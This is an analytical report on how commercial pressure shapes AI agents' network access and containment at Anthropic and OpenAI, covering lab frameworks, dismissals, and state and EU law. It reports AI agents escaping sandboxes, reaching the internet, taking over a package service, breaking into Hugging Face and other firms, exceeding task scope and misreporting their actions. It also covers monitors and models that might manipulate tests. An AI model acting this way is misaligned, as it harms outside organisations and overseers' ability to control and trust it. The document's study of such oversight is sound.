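Early access can give partners time to find and repair flaws in widely used software before attackers have a similar model, which benefits everyone who uses the software. The advantage shrinks as comparable models spread, and partners gain less if they find flaws faster than they can repair them.

The risk grows with the number of partners, because each one adds another network to configure, another set of credentials to protect and more staff who can make mistakes. If each partner had a 1% chance of a serious containment failure in a year, and failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure among 10 partners would be

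1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

With 150 partners, it would be about 78%. These numbers are invented, and a shared supplier like Irregular can cause several failures at once. Still, the example shows why a developer might begin with the organisations that protect the most people. Each partner adds about the same risk, but the first few maintainers of essential software may bring most of the benefit.

Partners also lose a protection that public customers have. Anthropic found that the classifiers on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. Claude Code's auto-mode classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the attack looked like an ordinary exercise. A general reviewer could therefore replace some of the missing protection, but it would have trouble telling authorised security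 work from an attack on the wrong target.

With fewer outside checks, the model's own training matters more, and Mythos 5's training had a weakness. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't complete a task, and another without them. It chose the version without the exercises, partly because employees found it much more usable, but now believes that leaving them out was a mistake.

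A developer can give defenders a permissive model while limiting what they connect it to. Defenders can often search for flaws in a copy of the software in an offline sandbox. A partner that needs to test a live system can let the model connect only to that system, and only during the test. The model could still damage that system, but it would have much less opportunity to attack anyone else.

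## How does pressure to widen access reach these decisions?

Developers have commercial and practical reasons to give models wider access sooner. A rival may release a stronger product, a company's own engineers may depend on agents for their work, and safeguards take computing power and staff. The public evidence is mostly about these incentives rather than whether they changed any access decisions.

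### Competition and OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause for the case in which a rival develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" in that area. It sets three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
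- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause dates from April 2025. OpenAI does not appear to have used it, and in August 2026 the company made its safeguards stricter.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. A person planning an attack will probably choose the least protected model, so if a rival's model already gives him the help he wants, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. The argument is much weaker for network access, because an agent that escapes from OpenAI's sandbox does damage of its own, whatever a rival's agents are doing. For example, if two developers each have a 2% chance of a serious escape in a year, and the escapes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 4%. If one developer relaxes its network limits and its own chance rises to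 5%, the combined chance becomes

1 − (0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 7%

OpenAI would therefore struggle to meet its first condition if it relaxed network limits. But the clause does not exclude those limits, because the safeguards for a model rated High for cybersecurity include protection against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use.

Competition can also affect an ordinary review. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that rivals' models already create and any public evidence of the rivals' safeguards. OpenAI does not promise to announce when this has affected a decision. The group also tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible, but a team that wants to keep a network connection can use it to argue against closing the connection.

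More frequent releases have already changed how OpenAI tests its models. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI explained that its reviews start with automated tests because it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals do not act

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy's first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

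Since version 3 (February 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has separated what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from its recommendations for the whole industry. In version 3.4 (2026), Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

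Some of Anthropic's commitments still depend on its rivals. It commits to try to match a rival's better safeguards, however capable the models are. Its commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or are associated with AI dramatically speeding up progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
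| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
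| Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A rival has a highly capable model, or soon will, and its safeguards are weak | No specific commitment to delay |

In the last situation, competitive pressure would be strongest and Anthropic would be freest to continue. The company says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover, but acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. This now matters in practice because Anthropic stated in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

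The policy has little direct effect on individual access grants. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that models with extensive access to sensitive systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. It expects this to involve access restrictions, among other measures. Its own plan for this risk, however, is to describe its models, monitoring and overall level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects to keep meeting the recommendation but gives no guarantee, because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests. Anthropic could therefore widen a staff agent's access without breaking a specific commitment, as long as it accounted for the risk.

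In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has basically given up firm barriers to release and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he prefers openly changing the policy to quietly breaking it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic author's personal views, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. The earlier promise was therefore less binding than it looked, but Anthropic would have had to revise it publicly before proceeding without adequate safeguards. Under version 3, it may only have to explain its reasoning.

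Anthropic also restricted some access after the rewrite. Within about two months, it had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release and begun the security effort that closed its clusters' outbound connections. These decisions are evidence of restraint, but they do not show what Anthropic would do if a rival with weak safeguards were ahead.

### When agents do most of the work

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. A restriction that slows agents therefore slows almost all of Anthropic's programming.

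A company can roughly estimate how much output a restriction loses by multiplying the share of work that agents do by how much the restriction slows them. If a network rule slows agents by 10%, the company loses about 1% of its output when agents write a tenth of its code, and about 9% when they write nine-tenths. The real loss may be smaller, because lines of code are a poor measure of value and engineers can do other work while an agent waits.

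Human review also becomes harder to sustain. An engineer who checked 200 lines a day in 2024 would have to check 9,000 if the amount to review grew as fast as Anthropic's code. Reading every line would then take most of the staff's time, which would give developers a strong reason to use automated reviewers or let some changes through with less scrutiny.

Pressure to widen access can arise without an order from an executive. When a blocked website stops an engineer's agent, the engineer has an immediate reason to request an exception. The benefit of the block is harder to see, because it may be an incident that never happens. The request may well be reasonable, since the engineer often understands the task better than the security team.

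Relying more on agents is also a reason to limit them more tightly. If agents write most of a company's code, a model that introduces security flaws can affect far more of the company's systems than it could when people wrote most of the code.

### The price of control

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors, though the figure varies a lot between kinds of work. With a fixed compute budget, a team that previously ran 1,200 identical tests could now run 1,000 and use the rest for monitoring. The percentage covers only monitored work, so it does not mean that OpenAI uses 20% of all its computing power for safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company attributed the added compute to internal research.

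The monitoring rule generally applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so a team whose model is close to that level could save a sixth of its computing budget if the company rated the model just below it. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has rated a model too low for this reason, but the incentive is a good reason for someone outside the team to assess the model's capability.

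Security measures require more than computing power. OpenAI said securing its research environments had required substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays" to frontier research. It did not say how much money or staff time this took.

Anthropic paid much of its cost in staff time. If each of the roughly 150 product engineers it moved to security, reliability and privacy spent three months on this work, the total would be

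150 × 3/12 = 37.5 years of one engineer's work

Anthropic also moved some researchers and delayed most new product features, so the full cost was higher. It had started the work in April because it believed its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

Heavy spending on controls can greatly reduce risk, but the company says this effort did not cover tests, particularly those run by outside firms. The incidents it disclosed in July happened during these externally run tests.

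Anthropic was also producing training environments faster than it could vet them, which shows how speed can weaken a check without anyone deciding to weaken it. If teams build 100 environments a week and reviewers can check only 80, the backlog reaches 200 after ten weeks. The company can slow the builders, hire reviewers, make training wait or check each environment less carefully. Only the last option requires no immediate delay or spending. Anthropic eventually held up the builders with its month-long freeze in April.

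### When has pressure changed a decision?

Anthropic and OpenAI have explained a few of their decisions to widen access or loosen a control. In each case, the company said that the change would make the product or agent more useful, or that people trusted it more.

| Decision | Reason given | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moved the loop that chooses Cowork's actions outside its virtual machine | Cowork stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start | Slightly weaker isolation |
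| Anthropic replaced most permission prompts in Claude Code with a classifier | Users approved nearly every prompt or skipped the checks | People decide on fewer actions |
| Anthropic's staff gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models | It seemed very reliable in early use | Failures could do more damage |
| OpenAI connected training and test sandboxes to a package service | Some tasks needed software packages | Agents gained an indirect route to the internet |
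| OpenAI adjusted the monitor on its long-running model | The first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted people often | The agent works longer without a pause |

Some of these decisions may also have improved safety. For example, the Claude Code classifier caught far more dangerous commands than distracted people did. Neither company cited a rival's product or a release date as the reason for any of the five decisions. Commercial pressure may still have contributed, since a more useful agent is easier to sell, but this is an inference.

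Pressure could have mattered most on June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test need not stop, and on July 7, when someone allowed tests to resume. A deadline could have influenced either decision, but OpenAI has not published enough of its employees' reasoning to tell.

Press reports often suggest that an incentive caused an event by mentioning the two together. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, mentions concerns about weaker oversight as OpenAI prepares for a major stock-market listing. A listing could make managers more eager to release products, but the summary gives no evidence that this one affected an access decision. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team.

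Fortune (2024) reported that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. Jan Leike, who had left for Anthropic, said that safety culture and processes at OpenAI "have taken a back seat to shiny products". These older accounts make commercial influence on access more plausible, but Leike was describing the company's general priorities and did not link his remark to a particular tool or network connection.

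To establish whether pressure influenced a decision to widen access, an outsider would need to know who requested the access, what deadline they faced, who objected and why the approver agreed. Anthropic and OpenAI have published very little of this information, even for the incidents they have investigated in detail.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the company had planned to launch it within days or weeks, aiming for October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected to offer it in ChatGPT and in Codex, where it would have acted on customers' files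 and run commands.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also did poorly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization," because it continued with tasks without asking the user for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

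The second problem was about access. Codex's sandbox and approval rules would have contained some of this behaviour, and OpenAI could have offered the model with fewer tools, but it chose not to release the model at all. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jain added that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as in products. If the model only narrowly failed, the decision is better evidence of restraint than rejecting an obviously dangerous model would be, because it is easier to find reasons to release a model that almost passes.

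Some circumstances made the decision easier. OpenAI already expected to have more capable models, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the delay was fairly short. The company was also under pressure to show restraint. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had joined calls that month for slower AI development, according to a photo caption in The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Releasing a model that had done poorly in safety tests would have been embarrassing so soon afterwards.

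OpenAI paused training for two weeks and put many Astra jobs on hold, which is further evidence that it will accept delays, but it did both after its agents had broken into another company. Anthropic's April security effort is better evidence of a developer accepting delay before a serious incident forced it to.

Zeff called the cancelled release a rare case of a major developer dropping a model over safety. Outsiders would also be unlikely to hear whether a security engineer refused a researcher's request for a network connection or gave in. The known cases of restraint are therefore weak evidence of how often pressure succeeds in routine decisions.

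### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Staff who notice that a model is being given risky access can resist pressure only if they are willing to object. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. That month, the three publicly disputed the company's reasons for firing them.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publicly describe the violations in detail.

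The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

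The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with a trusted evaluator, since information about security flaws could help an attacker. It could also apply such a policy more strictly to people whose work is inconvenient. To know which happened here, we would need to see the policy, the messages in question and examples of how OpenAI treated similar cases. The company's stated reason does have a precedent. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI fired two researchers in 2024, one of them from a safety team, for allegedly leaking information.

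The fired researchers also warned that communications about the firings had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others. Both review OpenAI's riskiest decisions and depend on staff for much of their information.

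People may become more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct, because they may not know which conversations with outsiders are safe. This matters most when few people know about a problem, as may have been the case in May, when one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board. For example, with invented figures, if two employees notice a dangerous connection and each independently has a 30% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 51%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one objects falls to about 10%. Nobody has published a measurement of how the dismissals affected OpenAI's staff.

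Both companies promise ways to object internally. Any OpenAI employee can raise concerns about possible violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches of its policy, promises those who file them protection from retaliation, and updates its board on the reports every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

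An employee who objects to a network connection may be unable to show that it breaches a published framework, because these frameworks rarely identify who may approve such connections. A promise to protect internal reports also does not specify what a researcher may tell an outside evaluator.

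## What do laws and outside reviewers require?

California law protects some employees who report safety concerns, and lets the state penalise a large developer for breaking its own published framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has a broader one with much larger fines. These laws leave the developer to decide which tools and network connections a model may have. They mostly require the developer to explain how it manages severe risks, keep to what it has written and report certain failures.

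| Law | Does staff use count? | Do tests before release count? | Who checks | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes, if it could pose a catastrophic risk | Mainly through the developer's own framework | Office of Emergency Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
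| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Same | Same | An independent auditor and the state's emergency agency; the Attorney General can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Disputed | Generally exempt; disputed if a model escapes | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

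### California makes the framework enforceable

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

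The framework has to explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. The developer has to comply with its framework, so any network rule in it has legal force. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, lists sandboxes with restricted outbound access, so an unrestricted sandbox might breach it.

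This arrangement gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Suppose one company promises in its framework that hacking tests will have no internet connection, and another promises only "appropriate" network controls. If an engineer at each company opens the same connection, the Attorney General has a much stronger case against the first company. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

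The law doesn't define "extensively". A month of use by most of a company's programmers would presumably qualify, but it's less clear whether a test with 1,200 agents would. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment, so the developer doesn't have to publish its release report first.

SB 53 requires large developers to summarize any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send the summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office can read the summaries, but the law gives it no power to reject one or order a change. The public cannot see them. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that amendments removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements. Other amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed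 contractors from the whistleblower protections.

### Would the Hugging Face break-in have been reportable?

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
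- a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, but SB 53 does not clearly require a developer to report that its agents have broken into another company. Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or anything close to $1 billion in damage from the incident, so the best argument for a mandatory report would be that the agents deceived OpenAI. The law excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, though that exclusion might not apply because ExploitGym measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI. However, many of the agents wrote openly in their reasoning that they were exceeding their task, which makes deception harder to show.

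The deadline also depends on when the developer learns of the incident. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents in Irregular's test environments went undetected for about seven months, and California's 15-day period would not have started until Anthropic discovered it. New York's RAISE Act uses the same four categories but allows only 72 hours, counted from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. At OpenAI, one team saw unauthorised internet access in late May. If such an event met the definition, lawyers could argue over whether the team's knowledge counted as the company's, and a shorter deadline would help little if the information never reached the people who file reports.

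### Which employees does the law protect?

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably covers a security engineer who responds to alerts, but it might not cover a researcher who notices a risky network connection while preparing a dataset. California's general whistleblower law may still protect the researcher.

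To be protected under SB 53, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A single badly configured sandbox might not meet that standard. The law protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's managers and certain colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would not clearly have protected the OpenAI researcher who says the company fired him over how he communicated with METR.

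The protection is strong for those it covers. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who files a report through it. A court deciding whether to order temporary relief must consider whether the company's conduct could discourage other employees from speaking up.

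### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law but gives the state somewhat more influence. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and the new office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries. The office can also write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, as Pozza, Scott and White also point out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It could use that power to ask for more information after an incident. RAISE lacks California's whistleblower protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

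A large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's identity, owners and contacts. The office that receives it does not assess whether the model or its network access is safe before accepting the statement.

Illinois's SB 315 is the only one of the three state laws to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state House of Representatives passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in July 2026. A large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

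Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the findings. The developer can require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking.

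The auditor has to determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain material deviations and assess internal controls. These controls include whether the developer has appointed senior staff to carry out its duties and given them enough authority. If the developer's framework requires approval for outbound connections, the auditor could ask for the approvals and compare them with the actual network settings. The auditor has less to check those settings against if the framework doesn't cover connections.

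An annual audit is better suited to finding weak procedures than to stopping an incident. At OpenAI, the tests were shut down less than two months after the agents first used the package service to reach the internet. An auditor who arrived in December could have traced who made each decision but would have been too late to stop the agents in July. The law lets the auditor recommend improvements but not halt a model or close a connection. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and the Attorney General can also see only a redacted version.

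The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million a year. A larger developer might lose more by delaying a training run for a few days, so it may worry more about publicity or a lawsuit than about the fine.

### Does the EU's exemption cover a sandbox test?

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, explains how they can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

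That chapter comes closer to regulating tools than the state laws do. It lists a model's access to tools as a possible source of risk and suggests reassessing a model when it gains new ones. It requires security measures against a model copying out its own weights or carrying out sabotage. It also calls for independent outside evaluations, with some exceptions, and generally allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But it doesn't create a process for outsiders to approve each connection.

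Whether these duties apply to a test is disputed. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is "placed on the market" or put into service. Recital 25, in the Act's explanatory introduction (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), applies the same exclusion to research and testing aimed at a future product. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a developer has put an escaped agent into service.

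A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The exemption excludes real-world testing, which may help the Commission, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained environment. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial outside a laboratory or simulation, which doesn't fit OpenAI's test well. A developer that deliberately gave a test agent live internet access would find the exemption harder to claim. A developer testing a model it already sold in the EU would also find it harder to claim, because the exemption covers only the period before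 release.

On the wording alone, Scannell has the stronger argument about the sandbox test. The Commission's position is easier to defend for the harm that followed, but it would awkwardly leave the AI Office able to penalise the developer after an escape without being able to require a safer sandbox before the test. The threat of a fine would still give the developer a reason to build one.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the EU AI Act could apply once a developer deploys a system internally, or when people in the EU use its output. However, a recital in the Act excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes code for public products might not qualify for this exclusion, though a model used only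 for research would be more likely to.

### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported that the office can obtain access to models and restrict them from the market. The maximum fine, also reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face New EU AI Crackdown as Regulators Gain Enforcement Power* (2026), is far larger than any of the state penalties. At 3% of annual revenue, it would be $900 million for a developer with $30 billion in revenue.

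The Commission first used these powers that month, when it demanded information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By mid-October it had sent requests to Anthropic and OpenAI, after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily to be insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question is directly relevant to network access, although the Act does not prescribe a particular sandbox. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the two companies' cases as the first enforcement test of the EU's rules.

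As of December 6, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies, perhaps starting in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This theory would let the Commission examine decisions made before the escape, so it conflicts with the exemption more directly than a case limited to the resulting harm would.

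Google disclosed a similar incident in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a security test after guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. The reported plans for formal investigations name only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Bot Mutiny reports that the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies. A legal non-profit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. A court could find the break-in unlawful without deciding whether OpenAI should have approved the package service's internet connection.

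### What could METR and Redwood see?

The reviewers who have seen most of the internal evidence got access by agreement with the developers. METR and Redwood Research had six days on site at OpenAI and concentrated on about one week of events in July. They were able to count the agents on the message board and study how the agents worked together. The agents had first reached the internet through the package service 54 days before the tests stopped, so the week covered roughly an eighth of that period. The week did not include June 27, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, so the review is much better evidence of what the agents did than of how OpenAI made its access decisions.

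METR reviewed the internal version of Anthropic's August Risk Report in October and agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Its main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the adequacy of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

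A developer could misuse that conclusion to justify wider access. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, the conclusion weakens with each more capable model, even if permissions stay the same. New tools can also make an existing model more capable.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. But METR was still relying on material that Anthropic had selected and written. METR has wider access for its pending investigation of Anthropic's four testing incidents.

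### Can an outsider block an access decision?

METR and Redwood could criticise the companies' decisions, but neither developer has said it gave them the power to refuse a connection or stop a test. The state laws don't give that power to their agencies or auditors either, although an Attorney General can seek penalties afterwards. The EU's AI Office can restrict a model's sale, which gives it strong power over public products but less over a research model that the developer never plans to sell.

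The White House has arranged a voluntary form of outside review. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These dates carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.)

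The companies' commitments under the accord are all voluntary. The standards are due a month after the auditors are, so the auditors may at first have to use each company's own rules. A useful standard would let them see approvals for network exceptions as well as the company's written policy. Reuters' account does not mention whether auditors can block a decision.

Two proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

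Requiring approval before release would not have stopped OpenAI's July tests, because the company did not plan to release the main model involved. Evaluators inside the company might have learned of the agents' message board while the tests were running. They would also have needed the authority to act on it, since OpenAI's own staff found the board and did not stop the test.

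## Which decision structures can hold against that pressure?

The laws leave most access decisions to the developer, so whether a risky connection stays closed depends mainly on who in the company can open it and what happens when a team with a deadline asks for access. Five structures could help a developer resist such a request, and some companies already use parts of them.

| Structure | How it works | What would show that it held |
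|---|---|---|
| Default-deny with recorded exceptions | The network blocks every connection that nobody has approved, and a log records each approval | The log contains refusals and expired exceptions, and escape attempts fail at the block |
| Independent approvers | People outside the requesting team grant access and can stop the work | They refused or stopped something that a senior manager wanted |
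| Capability trigger | Stricter limits apply once a model shows a dangerous ability that the developer described in advance | Work stopped after the finding, and nobody had moved the threshold |
| Board or trust with a veto | Directors or trustees can overrule the chief executive | They learned of a risky decision in time and changed it |
| Outside constraint | A regulator, an auditor or an agreement among competitors limits several developers at once | A developer accepted a delay it would otherwise have avoided, and an outsider confirmed it |

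Useful evidence of whether a structure works comes from cases in which someone influential wanted more access and got less, or got it later. A long record of approvals doesn't show whether the structure works, because the requests may all have been harmless.

### What happened in the known cases

| Case, all in 2026 | Who wanted access | Who decided | What constrained them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
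| Claude Mythos Preview, staff use | Anthropic's staff | Research leadership reviewed the testers' recommendation | A 24-hour check | Staff got access, and the worst behaviour appeared afterwards |
| Claude Mythos Preview, release | Customers | Anthropic; no person named | Its estimate of the possible damage | Only selected partners got the model |
| Anthropic's clusters | Staff using agents | Its security team led the effort | A new default-deny rule | Outbound connections closed; exceptions not published |
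| Sub-agents on a sensitive cluster | An employee's agent | Nobody; old instructions turned off the checks | The cluster's own permissions | A sub-agent deleted many jobs |
| OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI's staff | Not disclosed | Existing evaluations and a limited first stage | It evaded its sandbox; OpenAI paused access, then restored it |
| OpenAI's hacking test, June 27 | The researchers running it | On-call staff advised that it need not stop | No 30-minute rule yet | Agents took lasting control of the package service |
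| OpenAI's restart, July 7 | The same researchers | Not disclosed | A repair and three failed connection attempts | An agent reached the internet early on July 8 |
| Astra, August | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI; no person named | A possible Critical rating | Work without the new controls stopped |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had planned a public release | OpenAI; no person named | Safety tests | OpenAI cancelled the release |
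| Irregular's tests | Nobody intended internet access | Nobody; neither side knew the machines were online | A prompt saying there was no internet | Models attacked real organisations |
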